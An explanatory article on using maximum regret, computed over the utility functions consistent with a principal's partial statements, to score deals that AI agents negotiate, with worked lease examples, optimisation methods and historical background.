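# Maximum regret as a score for deals negotiated by AI delegates

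## Judging a deal when the principal's wishes are only partly known

Maximum regret is a measure from decision theory of how much someone might lose by a choice. For a negotiated deal, it is the most a person could lose by getting that deal instead of the best other one, given everything they have said about what they want. Decision theorists mostly use the measure before a choice, in the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. It can also be used to judge a deal that someone else has already signed, as AI agents now do for people. No published benchmark appears to score AI agents this way, although the parts of the score are old and well understood.

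A tenant looking for a flat tells an AI agent only that rent matters at least as much to her as a flexible lease, and that flexibility matters at least as much as the move-in date. The agent bargains with a landlord and signs a lease at a good rent that ties her in for ten months. We can't tell from her instructions whether the lease served her, because they fit both a tenant who wants a long tie-in for less money and one who would happily have paid more for the freedom to leave.

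People already delegate bargaining with instructions about this limited. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Claude models interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, then bargained with one another without any human approving the deals. In the run that counted, the models struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

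The same experiment gives a reason not to judge such deals only by asking the people concerned. In two further runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model. When the stronger model sold an item in one run and the weaker model sold it in the other, the stronger model got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of these runs and the stronger in the other, 11 preferred the bundle of trades that the weaker one had got them. Some of those 11 may have been right, since they cared about more than price. But people who see only their own deal can't easily tell whether they missed a better one.

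### The parties, the deal and the option of walking away

The tenant is the *principal*, the person or organisation the AI agent negotiates for. The agent is her *delegate*, and the landlord is the *counterpart*. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the same three roles and lists products that already act as delegates, including Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and a Google service that rings small businesses to ask about prices. The paper tests loyalty by checking whether the delegate reveals the principal's secrets, gives in under pressure or refuses her reasonable requests. A delegate could pass all three checks and still negotiate a poor lease.

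An *issue* is anything the parties have to settle, here the rent, the length of the tie-in and the move-in date. A *deal* is a complete agreement, with one setting for each issue. The number of possible deals grows quickly as issues are added. Five rents, four tie-ins and three dates make sixty possible leases. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes houses by 20 attributes, which gives 47,775,744 combinations, far too many for a person to rank.

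The tenant's *no-deal outcome* is what happens to her if the parties don't agree. Negotiation researchers usually call this a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Sebenius (2017) argues in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that the term misleads people because it suggests walking away and managing alone. The tenant's best alternative to this lease may be a lease from another landlord, or another week of haggling with the same one. The value of that alternative to her sets her *reservation value*, the least that a deal must be worth before she should accept it. The landlord has a reservation value too. The deals that both sides prefer to their no-deal outcomes make up the *zone of possible agreement*. If a seller will take no less than $12,000 for a car and a buyer will pay no more than $13,000, the zone is every price in between.

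When a deal covers several issues and the principal has said little, her edge of that zone is hard to locate. Suppose that saying no means staying in an expensive flat that she can leave at any time. The signed lease is better than staying if rent matters far more to her than flexibility, but it may not be if the two matter about equally. Whether the delegate should have signed anything at all can therefore depend on preferences she never stated.

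### Turning remarks into weights

To do anything with her remarks, a judge needs a model of what a deal is worth to her. The simplest in common use is *additive utility*. Each issue gets a score between 0, for the worst setting on the table, and 1, for the best. Each issue also gets a weight, and the utility of a deal is the weighted sum of its scores:

utility of a deal = w(rent) × rent score + w(flexibility) × flexibility score + w(date) × date score

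The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. Each weight is the value of moving an issue from its worst setting to its best, so the weight on rent depends on the range of rents available. If all the available flats had rents within ten dollars of each other, even a very thrifty tenant could reasonably give rent a small weight.

Suppose rents range from $1,600 a month down to $1,100 and tie-ins from twelve months down to two, with scores rising evenly as each falls. The delegate signed lease A below, but the landlord would also have accepted lease B.

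| Issue | Lease A (signed) | Lease B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per month | $1,200 (score 0.8) | $1,350 (score 0.5) |
| Tie-in | 10 months (score 0.2) | 3 months (score 0.9) |
| Move-in date | 1 March (score 0.5) | 1 March (score 0.5) |

The tenant's two remarks translate into linear inequalities. "Rent matters at least as much as flexibility" becomes w(rent) ≥ w(flexibility), and her other remark becomes w(flexibility) ≥ w(date). Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a straight line and rules out the weights on one side.

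Each set of three weights that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Her remarks fit only one of the six possible orders of importance for the three issues, so they leave a smaller triangle with exactly a sixth of the area. At one corner, she cares only about rent; at another, rent and flexibility count equally and the date not at all; at the third, all three issues count equally. Every point inside the smaller triangle is consistent with everything she said. The utility functions that these points describe are her *consistent utilities*, which Boutilier and colleagues call the feasible utility set.

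Remarks about whole deals work the same way. If she had preferred lease B to lease A, then B's advantage on flexibility, 0.7 × w(flexibility), would have to be at least as large as A's advantage on rent, 0.3 × w(rent), which makes another straight cut through the triangle. Boutilier and colleagues also treat answers to such comparison questions as linear constraints on the utility function.

The assumption of additivity is false for some tenants. A tenant might value a flexible lease highly if she moves in before a new job starts and very little if she moves in afterwards, so the value of flexibility depends on the move-in date. Boutilier and colleagues allow for this by scoring small groups of issues together. In their housing example, a buyer needs both a large yard and a fence before a pool is possible. Such a model has more numbers to determine, but the utility is still a sum, and preference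 statements still become linear inequalities.

A delegate shouldn't keep asking questions until only one point is left, partly because people run out of patience. Boutilier and colleagues add that a good decision often needs only a small part of the information. There may also be no single point to find. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how AI agents work with users, includes preferences that the user withholds, preferences that are flexible, and some that the user hasn't formed when the conversation starts. For example, a tenant who has never thought about what three months' notice is worth to her has no number to give her delegate.

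### Regret when the utility function is known

Suppose her weights are known to be 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for flexibility and 0.2 for the date. Lease A is then worth 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.56 to her, and lease B is worth 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.62. The *regret* of a deal is the utility of the best available deal minus the utility of the deal signed. If A and B are the only deals available, signing A has a regret of 0.06 and signing B has a regret of zero.

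A figure like 0.06 is easier to interpret when converted into money. Under these weights, the whole $500 range of rents is worth 0.5, so 0.06 corresponds to $60 a month. By signing A when B was available, the delegate left her as badly off as if it had signed B at a rent $60 a month higher.

Regret is fairer to a delegate than utility alone because it compares the deal with the best one available. The computer scientist Cordone, in the lecture notes *Decision-making under ignorance*, describes the approach as caring "only about unnecessary losses". If a change in circumstances makes every option worse by the same amount, the regrets don't change. A delegate bargaining in a city of greedy landlords may bring back a lease with low utility but no regret, because no better lease was available.

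The calculation needs utilities with meaningful sizes. If outcomes are certain, a complete ranking of the deals is enough to choose the best one, but not to judge a delegate that chose another. Suppose the tenant ranked all sixty leases and the delegate signed the second. That lease could differ from her favourite by ten dollars in rent. It could also rank second if her favourite was the only one that let her leave when her job moves and the other fifty-nine were all about equally bad. Boutilier and colleagues make the general point that, without some information about strength of preference, one can't say how good a choice is unless it is the best.

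The tenant ranked three issues but didn't say how strongly she felt about each. Those strengths come from the model's assumptions, one of which is that a cut in rent from $1,600 to $1,500 is worth as much to her as a cut from $1,200 to $1,100. That may be a sensible guess, but any regret calculated for her depends on it.

If her weights are instead 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which fit her two remarks just as well, lease A scores 0.65 and lease B scores 0.58. Lease A is then the better lease, and its regret is zero. The choice that cost her the equivalent of $60 a month under the earlier weights is now the right one, even though the lease, the landlord and her instructions are the same.

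### Four ways to judge the lease

Lease A's regret therefore varies across the points of her triangle, and whoever judges the delegate has to decide how to handle that variation.

One possibility is to score the lease by its maximum regret, which is the largest regret under any utility function that fits the principal's statements. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as letting an adversary pick, from those functions, the one that makes the lease look as bad as possible. If the model is right and her statements were true, she has lost no more than the maximum regret compared with the other deals considered.

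Another method is to average a deal's regret over the possible sets of weights, after deciding how probable each set is. The average and the worst case can favour different deals. Cordone gives a small table of four options and four scenarios, which can be read here as four deals and four sets of weights. One option has regrets of 0, 2, 1 and 0, while another has a regret of 1 in every scenario. If the scenarios are equally probable, the first has the lower average regret, 0.75 against 1, but the second has the lower maximum regret, 1 against 2. Someone who trusts the probabilities has good reason to use the average, but someone who doesn't know how to assign them may prefer the worst case, which doesn't require them.

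A more cautious judge might decline to give a number and only rule out deals that are clearly inferior. If the delegate had signed lease A's terms at $1,300 a month when $1,200 was available, the tenant would have been worse off under every consistent utility, because her remarks imply that rent has some weight. This judge would call that a mistake, but could not rank the actual leases A and B, because each is better for some tenant who would have given the same instructions.

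The last approach removes the uncertainty before bargaining starts by giving the delegate one complete utility function and scoring it against that function. Researchers who test AI negotiators commonly do this. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each agent's utility is a private weighted sum over the features of a contract, and this sum also determines the agent's reservation value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) fixes the payoff in advance and compares the agent's bargaining with what game theory predicts. Every deal then has exactly one regret value. However, the principal in such a test knows her exact weights and has told the delegate all of them.

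## How the maximum regret of a deal is computed

To find the maximum regret of a signed deal, a judge looks for a rival deal that the delegate could have signed and a utility function consistent with the principal's statements, choosing the pair that makes the rival better than the signed deal by the largest amount. Boutilier and colleagues define the calculation in three stages. In the formulas below, x is the signed deal, x′ is a rival deal, A is the set of alternatives and U is the set of consistent utility functions.

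The *pairwise regret* of x against one rival is the most that the rival could be worth over and above x:

R(x, x′) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

The *maximum regret* of x is its largest pairwise regret against any alternative:

MR(x) = max over x′ in A of R(x, x′)

The *minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any alternative achieves:

MMR = min over x in A of MR(x)

A deal that achieves this minimum is a *minimax deal*. A deal's *witness* is the rival and the utility function that together produce its maximum regret. If the delegate's developer disputes a bad score, the judge can point to the witness, a particular lease and a kind of tenant who would have wanted it.

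The signed deal is itself one of the alternatives, so its maximum regret is never below zero. Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* describes the measure as a deal's distance from being "necessarily optimal", meaning the best deal under every consistent utility function. Only a necessarily optimal deal has a maximum regret of zero.

A judge can do the two maximisations in either order. One way is to take each rival deal in turn and find the utility function that favours it most. The other is to take each utility function in turn and find the best deal under it. Both orders give the same number, but one may take far less work, depending on whether there are fewer rivals or fewer utility functions to check.

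### Four leases and three corners

Suppose the landlord would have agreed to any of four leases, and the delegate signed Deal 1. The tenant's two remarks are the same as before, so her possible weights still form the smaller triangle, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Scores on each issue now run from 0 to 100 to avoid most decimals.

The table shows what each lease is worth at each corner, with its regret there in brackets.

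| Lease (rent, flexibility, date) | Only rent counts | Rent and flexibility count equally | All three count equally | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 (60, 60, 60), signed | 60 (30) | 60 (10) | 60 (0) | 30 |
| Deal 2 (90, 20, 30) | 90 (0) | 55 (15) | 46.7 (13.3) | 15 |
| Deal 3 (50, 90, 40) | 50 (40) | 70 (0) | 60 (0) | 40 |
| Deal 4 (80, 50, 20) | 80 (10) | 65 (5) | 50 (10) | 10 |

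In the first column, Deal 2 is best at 90 points, so Deal 1 has a regret of 30. In the second, Deal 3 is best at 70, so Deal 1 has a regret of 10. When all three issues count equally, Deals 1 and 3 tie for best, so Deal 1 has no regret. Deal 1, the signed lease, therefore has a maximum regret of 30, and the witness is Deal 2 together with a tenant who cares only about rent. If rents run from $1,600 down to $1,100 as before, that tenant is paying $1,300 a month under Deal 1 when she could have paid $1,150 under Deal 2.

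Deal 4 is the minimax deal, with a maximum regret of 10. Without more information from the tenant, none of these leases could have a lower maximum regret. A judge can therefore see that the tenant's brevity did not force the delegate to accept the signed lease's maximum regret of 30. All these figures assume that the four leases are the right ones to compare, and a longer or shorter list could change them.

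Deal 1 may be the best lease on the list for this tenant, even though its maximum regret is 30. If her weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which fit everything she said, Deal 1 is worth 60 and the next best lease is worth 59.

### What one more remark does to the figures

The delegate can also use the witness to choose a question to ask. Deal 1 scores badly because the tenant might care only about rent, so it would help to know whether that is plausible. Suppose she says rent should carry at most half the weight. Her answer rules out the corner where only rent counts and creates a new corner at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), where Deal 1 is worth 60 and the other three leases are worth 57.5 each.

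The maximum regret of Deal 1 falls from 30 to 10, and the witness is now Deal 3 with a tenant who cares equally about rent and flexibility. Deals 2 and 4 stay at 15 and 10, because their worst cases lie in a part of the triangle that the remark doesn't rule out. Deal 3 drops from 40, the highest of the four, to 2.5, and becomes the minimax deal. So one remark can change both the maximum regret of the signed lease and which lease the minimax rule recommends.

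A new remark can't raise a deal's maximum regret if it is consistent with what the tenant said earlier. It can only remove utility functions from the set, and a maximum over a smaller set can't be larger. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) note in *RIGA* that the same is true of the minimax regret, which is why a system can keep asking questions until this regret falls below some tolerance.

Boutilier and colleagues use this to choose which questions to ask. Their software considers the utility values that the current minimax deal and its witness depend on, and asks about the one with the widest range of possible values. In their simulations, this worked much better than asking about the value with the widest range anywhere in the model, which often concerned features irrelevant to the decision. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues prove in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) that finding the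 best set of questions is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

People also make mistakes when they answer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, allow for this with a margin of error. If someone says she prefers one outcome to another, they conclude only that the preferred outcome isn't worse by more than the margin. The constraint is still linear, so the methods described here still work, but it rules out fewer utility functions, so the maximum regret may be higher. If her answers flatly contradict one another, no utility function fits them all and the maximum regret is undefined. Benabbou and colleagues describe a program, NEMO-II, that then discards the oldest comparisons until some utility function fits the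 rest.

### Why checking the corners is enough

The triangle contains infinitely many sets of weights, and the table covers only three of them. To see why that is enough, take the advantage of Deal 2 over Deal 1:

30 × w(rent) − 40 × w(flexibility) − 30 × w(date)

A rival deal's advantage is a linear function of the weights. Every point in the triangle is a mixture of the three corners, and the advantage at that point is the same mixture of the advantages at the corners. For example, the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0) are 40% of the corner where only rent counts and 60% of the corner where rent and flexibility count equally. Deal 2's advantage is 30 at the first of these corners and −5 at the other, so at (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 5 = 9. A mixture of numbers can't be larger than the largest of them, so no point in the triangle gives Deal 2 a bigger advantage than its best corner. The same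 is true of every other rival, so the maximum regret always occurs at a corner.

Checking only the corners can miss a lease that is best at other weights. Deal 4 isn't the best lease at any corner, but at (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is worth 71, more than any other lease. Checking the corners is also not enough for some ratio scores, such as the loss divided by the gap between the best and worst deals, because that gap also changes with the weights.

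The weights must be limited in size. Otherwise, doubling them all would double every regret, and there would be no maximum. The usual limit is that the weights must add up to 1, although Wilson shows that the effect of this limit depends on the units in which the issues are measured.

According to Wilson, the work of scoring every deal on a list grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of corners, deals and issues. Scoring the sixty leases in the earlier example, with three corners and three issues, takes 540 multiplications.

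The number of corners can become very large. If a principal ranks twenty issues from most to least important, her possible weights have only twenty corners. If she instead says that no issue should carry more than a tenth of the weight, there are 184,756 corners, one for each way of choosing ten issues to carry a tenth each. This makes the corner method thousands of times slower, although her statement sounds no more complicated than a ranking.

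### One linear programme per rival

When there are too many corners, the judge can start from the rivals instead. A *linear programme* is the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves such problems quickly without listing the corners. To find the pairwise regret of Deal 1 against Deal 2, the judge maximises the expression for Deal 2's advantage, subject to:

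- w(rent) ≥ w(flexibility) ≥ w(date) ≥ 0
- w(rent) + w(flexibility) + w(date) = 1

The answer is 30. The programmes for Deals 3 and 4 give 10 and 20, so the largest of the three results is again 30. With twenty issues and a cap of a tenth on each weight, each programme would have only twenty variables and a few dozen constraints.

Scoring one lease out of sixty this way takes 59 linear programmes. Finding the minimax deal by brute force takes 3,540, one for each ordered pair of different leases. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, used a database of 186 rental apartments, which would need 185 programmes to score one apartment and 34,410 to score them all. They avoid most of these comparisons by testing promising apartments against a short list of strong rivals and adding to the list only when it is missing a rival that matters.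 They report that, in practice, the work then grows in proportion to the size of the database rather than its square.

Linear programmes also work for some tenants whose preferences aren't additive, because the utility only has to be linear in the unknown numbers, not in the scores. Benabbou and colleagues use this for *ordered weighted averages*, which attach weights to the ranks of the scores rather than to the issues. A tenant who judges a lease mainly by its weakest point would put most of the weight on the lowest score, whichever issue it belongs to. Deal 1 would suit her very well, since its lowest score is 60 and no other lease's is above 40.

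They also consider a more flexible family, *Choquet integrals*, which can describe issues that reinforce or substitute for one another. These need a number for every possible group of issues, or about a million for twenty issues. If only pairs of issues can interact, 210 are enough, which a linear programme can handle easily.

### When there are too many deals to list

A contract with forty optional clauses has about a trillion versions, so a judge can't run a linear programme for each. If the deals and the utility function are described in small pieces, a solver can assemble the strongest rival deal without going through every version.

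Boutilier and colleagues do this by scoring small groups of issues together, as in their example of the yard, the fence and the pool. The formal name for such a model is *generalised additive utility*:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here x₁ is the part of the deal that concerns the first group, and so on. The groups may overlap. Additive utility is the special case in which each group contains one issue. The full housing model has 29 groups of at most three attributes, and its utility function has 160 numbers. Putting an upper and a lower bound on each takes 320 numbers, while bounding the utility of every possible house separately would take nearly 100 million.

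If the judge knows only such bounds, and each number can vary independently of the others, the judge subtracts the lowest possible value of the signed deal's setting from the highest possible value of the rival's setting for each group. The pairwise regret is the sum of these differences.

For example, suppose the tie-in and the move-in date form one group and rent forms another. The signed lease's tie-in and date are worth between 10 and 20 to the tenant, and its rent between 40 and 45. For a rival lease, the ranges are 30 to 50 and 25 to 30. The rival's largest possible advantage is 50 − 10 = 40 on tie-in and date and 30 − 40 = −10 on rent, so the pairwise regret is 40 − 10 = 30. If the two leases had the same rent, the rent group would contribute zero, however uncertain its value, because the same unknown number would count for both leases.

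To search all the rivals at once, the judge sets up an *integer programme*, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each setting of each group has a variable, which is 1 if the rival has that setting and 0 if it doesn't. The solver maximises the sum of the group regrets for the settings whose variables are 1. Some constraints keep the groups consistent, so that the rival can't have a March move-in date in one group and a May date in another. Others exclude unavailable deals. For example, if the landlord refuses to combine the lowest rent with the shortest tie-in, the variables for these two settings must add up to at most 1. The solution gives the maximum regret of the signed deal and the rival that produces it. The size of the programme depends on the number of settings in the groups, not the number of deals, so the housing model needs hundreds of variables rather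 than 48 million.

### When the tenant has compared whole leases

Bounding each number separately is not enough once the tenant has compared whole leases. If she says she prefers the signed lease to the rival in the last example, the signed lease can't have positive regret relative to that rival. But the calculation above would still give 30, because it sets each number to its own limit and leaves out her comparison, which links the numbers for rent to those for tie-in and date.

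The solver therefore has to choose the utility values and the rival at the same time. This creates a technical problem. The value of the rival is now a sum of products, each an unknown utility value U multiplied by a variable I that is 0 or 1, and a linear solver can't handle products of variables. Boutilier and colleagues replace each product with a new variable Y and add two constraints. If no setting can be worth more than 50, these are:

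- Y ≤ 50 × I
- Y ≤ U

When I is 0, the left constraint, Y ≤ 50 × I, stops Y from rising above zero. When I is 1, Y can be as large as U, and the solver makes it equal to U because it is maximising. So Y always equals the product, although every expression in the programme is linear. The trick requires non-negative utility values, which a judge can ensure by adding a constant. The solution now gives the judge both halves of the witness, a rival deal and a full utility function.

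Braziunas and Boutilier found a gap in the earlier treatment that matters when collecting the bounds. When two groups share an issue, the numbers in those groups aren't unique. Suppose the date belongs to one group with the tie-in and to another with the rent. Adding 10 points for a March date in one group and subtracting 10 in the other leaves the value of every lease unchanged. A tenant therefore can't give a definite answer when asked what a setting in one of these groups is worth to her.

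They solve this by asking about each group while holding the issues connected to it at fixed reference settings. The answers place every setting on a local scale from 0 to 1. A few questions about complete deals then fix how much each local scale counts in the total. Each local value is now multiplied by an unknown weight, which adds another product to the calculation. If the tenant's remarks about local values never link different groups, the solver can work out each group's worst case in advance with a small linear programme and treat it as a constant. The remaining products need a similar replacement of variables.

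### Finding the minimax deal

A judge who wants to know how low the maximum regret could have been must solve a bigger problem. The minimax deal has to be compared with every available deal, so an integer programme for finding it needs a constraint for each one, and there may be billions. Boutilier and colleagues use *constraint generation*, a standard technique in operations research that starts with very few constraints and adds others only as needed.

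In the example of the four leases, the calculation starts with a single threat, Deal 2 with a tenant who cares only about rent. Against that threat alone, the best choice is Deal 2, with a regret of zero. Zero is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because adding threats cannot lower it. The true maximum regret of Deal 2 is 15, which is an upper bound because the delegate could always have settled for Deal 2. The witness is Deal 3 with a tenant who cares equally about rent and flexibility, and it joins the list of threats.

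Against the two threats together, Deal 1 has a regret of 30, Deal 2 of 15, Deal 3 of 40 and Deal 4 of 10. Deal 4 has the lowest regret, so the lower bound rises to 10. Deal 4's true maximum regret is also 10, so the two bounds are equal, which proves that Deal 4 is the minimax deal. Four leases and three corners give twelve possible threats, and the method needed only two of them.

Each round includes calculating the maximum regret of a particular deal. A judge scores a delegate by doing this calculation once, for the signed deal, and needs the rest of the procedure only to find the minimax regret.

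In the 2006 experiments, the method needed only a tiny fraction of the possible constraints. For a car rental problem with 61,917,360,000 possible configurations, it found the minimax choice in 15 seconds after generating 63 constraints. For a housing problem with about 48 million configurations, it needed seven constraints and 0.48 seconds. In random problems with 30 variables, an average of 47 constraints out of about 28 million billion was enough. The experiments ran on 3.0 GHz personal computers with the commercial solver CPLEX 9.0, so the times are mostly of historical interest, but the number of constraints doesn't depend on the speed of the machine.

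The method also gives useful answers before it finishes. A harder version of the car-rental problem took 57 constraints and about 25 seconds, but the first ten constraints took 1.7 seconds and raised the lower bound quickly. A judge who stops early has that lower bound and can get an upper bound by calculating the maximum regret of the last deal found. Braziunas and Boutilier later reported that each new minimax solution took about one second on a car-rental problem of the same size, which is fast enough to run between questions.

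In the worst case the method has to generate all the constraints, and on the random problems its running time grew exponentially with the number of variables. Narrower bounds on the utility values helped considerably because they ruled out many deals. Boutilier and colleagues also describe how to write the whole problem as one integer programme of manageable size when the groups of issues overlap only a little, but constraint generation was usually faster.

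The upper and lower bounds also give a rough ceiling on the minimax regret without a solver. The ceiling is the sum of each group's widest range between the upper and lower bounds of any setting. In the example with tie-in and date in one group, the widest ranges are 20 and 5, assuming no other setting has a wider range, so some available lease has a maximum regret of 25 or less. The signed lease had a maximum regret of 30, so a judge could tell from this alone that the delegate hadn't signed the minimax deal.

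### Why scoring a deal is easier than finding the best one

Later work in complexity theory explains why these two tasks differ so much in difficulty. *Linear Objective Problems* (Grüne, Orlin and Wulf, 2026) studies cases in which each component of a solution has an uncertain cost or value between two known limits. Finding the maximum regret of a given solution requires checking only one scenario, in which every component of that solution is as bad as it can be and every other component is as good as it can be. This is the same idea as subtracting the signed deal's lowest values from the rival's highest ones.

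When travel times in a city are uncertain, a route's regret is greatest if every road on it takes its slowest time and every other road takes its fastest. An ordinary shortest-path search finds the fastest route under those times, and the maximum regret is how much longer the chosen route takes. Finding the route with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, even though finding the shortest route with known times is easy. *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) includes a problem that doesn't become this much harder, picking a fixed number of items at the lowest total cost. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the choice with the smallest maximum regret for that problem.

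When the ordinary problem is already hard, finding the solution with the smallest maximum regret is even harder. Grüne and colleagues prove that for a large class of such problems, including packing a knapsack and planning a travelling salesman's tour, finding this minimax solution is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. For problems in the more familiar class NP, the task is to decide whether a certain kind of solution exists, and a correct solution can be checked quickly. In a minimax problem, the task is to decide whether there is a deal that no rival beats by more than a certain amount, so checking even a correct deal requires ruling out every rival that might beat it by more.

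The result applies to contracts as well. The proof starts from a problem in which someone sets variables to true or false, subject to logical constraints, and each setting has an uncertain cost. A contract with optional clauses and rules about which can be combined has the same structure. Grüne and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no integer programme of reasonable size can fully express such a minimax problem. The billions of constraints in the car-rental problem therefore did not result from poor modelling. Constraint generation avoids listing them all in many practical cases, but it will sometimes fail.

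Scoring a single deal can also be hard. The one-scenario shortcut works only if the unknown values vary independently, which they no longer do once a tenant compares whole leases. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that computing maximum regret is NP-hard if the set of possible values can be any convex set, even when the problem is easy with known values. A judge with a list of sixty leases can still solve 59 linear programmes, but the difficulty matters for contracts with so many versions that only an integer programme can search them.

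Many newer algorithms save time by searching only some of the possibilities. Benabbou and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that generates possible sets of weights, finds a good solution for each, and calculates regret only among the solutions found so far. It runs in polynomial time if the problem can be solved in polynomial time when preferences are known, whereas an exact method based on corner points can take exponential time. On travelling-salesman problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, the user had to answer at most 25 questions. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) presents an algorithm for options with many attributes when the user cares about only a few of them.

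These algorithms are designed to recommend an option, so a judge should be careful about using them to score one. If the search misses the strongest rival, the computed maximum regret is too low, and the delegate looks better than it should. An exact integer-programming solver is safer, even when there isn't time to let it finish. It maintains a proven upper limit on the maximum regret as it runs, so a judge who stops it early can report that limit as the most the principal could have lost.

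## The case for scoring a delegate by its worst-case loss

Minimax regret began as a rule for people who don't know the facts. About fifty years later, researchers applied it to software that has the facts but not its user's preferences. Their reasons for using it also apply to scoring a delegate, but scoring involves more than picking a deal, because the scorer must also tell the delegate's mistakes apart from the effects of vague instructions.

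### From unknown weather to unknown preferences

In the early 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald began to develop a general theory of decisions under uncertainty, which included the minimax rule (see Manski 2019, *Econometrics For Decision Making*). Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's work in 1951 and explained the rule with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the weather is unknown. He measured the loss from each act against the best act for the weather that comes. Savage later called this loss regret, and his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) has several chapters on the rule.

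In the tenant's case, the delegate knows the rent, the tie-in and the date of each lease, but not how much each of them matters to her. The unknown is her weights rather than the weather. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues still described this use of the rule as recent. They also distinguish it from psychological theories in which people try to avoid feeling regret. Maximum regret doesn't measure a feeling, so a tenant may be delighted with a lease that scores high on it.

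Decision software already worked this way by 2000, when Luís Dias and João Clímaco published the method behind a program called VIP Analysis. The user scores each option on several criteria and says what she can about the weights, such as their order or their upper and lower limits. Dias's *VIP Analysis* lists the program's outputs, which include each option's "maximum loss of opportunity", another name for its maximum regret.

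Dias, in *A first-use tutorial for the VIP Analysis software*, works through a choice with the same form as the tenant's. A public power company in Washington State had to choose among nine sites for a nuclear plant. At first the analysts knew only the order of the six criteria: cost, human health, salmon, the economy, aesthetics and other species. Dias sets aside four sites whose value isn't certain to be above 0.8. Of the other five, two have both the lowest maximum regrets and the highest guaranteed values. The original study, whose analysts went on to ask for precise weights, had the same top two.

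Companies that buy from many suppliers have a similar problem. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields (2004), in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, found that buyers would give loose limits on what punctual delivery or a shorter list of suppliers was worth to them, but not exact figures, partly because the finance chief, the marketing staff and the plant managers wanted different things. The researchers used minimax regret partly "to measure the quality of an allocation" of contracts to suppliers. This is close to using regret as a score, although their own software had chosen the allocations.

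### Why not use probabilities?

Savage later rejected the rule for statistics. In his preface to the 1972 edition, he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods he had once hoped to justify. He thought that a person choosing for herself can always say how probable she finds each kind of weather, so she doesn't need a worst-case rule. His best argument for the rule was that when the members of a committee disagree about the probabilities, it offers a compromise that keeps the largest sacrifice by any member as small as possible.

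That argument fits a delegate's principal well. A company has an actual committee, and for a single tenant the committee is all the different tenants who could have given the same instructions. A delegate that signs the minimax deal minimizes the largest complaint any member could have.

Boutilier and colleagues argue, more practically, that a system serving many kinds of people would need a probability for every utility function they might have. Such probabilities are hard to justify and hard to calculate with, while limits on the weights are easier to collect and keep up to date. Avoiding probabilities also helps those who score delegates, because two judges who agree on the tenant's statements, the alternatives and the utility model will get the same maximum regret. If they also had to choose probabilities, a developer could blame a bad score on the judge's choice.

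Maximum regret is still informative for people who do have probabilities, because it limits the expected loss. For any probabilities p on the consistent utilities:

expected regret of x = sum over u of [p(u) × regret of x under u] ≤ MR(x)

Maximum regret is the highest expected loss that anyone could calculate while accepting the tenant's statements and the model, because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. Deal 1, the lease that the delegate signed in the earlier example, has regrets of 30, 10 and 0 at the three corners of the tenant's triangle. Someone who gives those corners probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects a loss of 15 + 3 + 0 = 18. Someone who is 90% sure that she cares only about rent, and puts the other 10% on the next corner, expects a loss of 28. Only someone who is certain that she cares only about rent expects a loss of 30. Someone who is certain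 that she weighs all three issues equally expects no loss.

Some clients want a guarantee even when a bad outcome is unlikely. Boutilier and colleagues report that companies using automated procurement tools did not want to "leave money on the table", however unlikely that was. Knowing that a method does well on average did little to reassure them if their own decision turned out badly. They wanted a limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions. This is a report from practice rather than a survey, and corporate buyers may be more cautious than people looking for a flat.

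### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics usually complain that minimax regret is too cautious. Part of this complaint applies to a different rule, which picks the deal with the highest worst-case utility, regardless of regret. Savage criticised Wald for failing to distinguish the two rules. He thought nobody had seriously justified the more cautious one, under which a person may keep acting as if she knew nothing, however much evidence she collects.

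The two rules disagree about the four leases. The more cautious rule picks Deal 1 because it is worth 60 whatever the tenant's weights are, while each of the others could be worth 50 or less. The minimax regret rule picks Deal 4 because a tenant who cares mostly about rent would give up a lot by choosing Deal 1's certain 60. So the delegate that signed Deal 1 may have been too cautious, and its high maximum regret penalizes that caution.

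Maximum regret still depends entirely on the least favourable tenant. Boutilier and colleagues reply that the worst case soon stops being very bad if the system asks good questions. They tested this in 2006 with simulated users. In each trial, a computer drew a random utility function consistent with some initial limits and used it to answer the system's questions. The system asked whether a particular setting, such as a size of car, was worth more than a certain amount. The results are averages over 45 trials.

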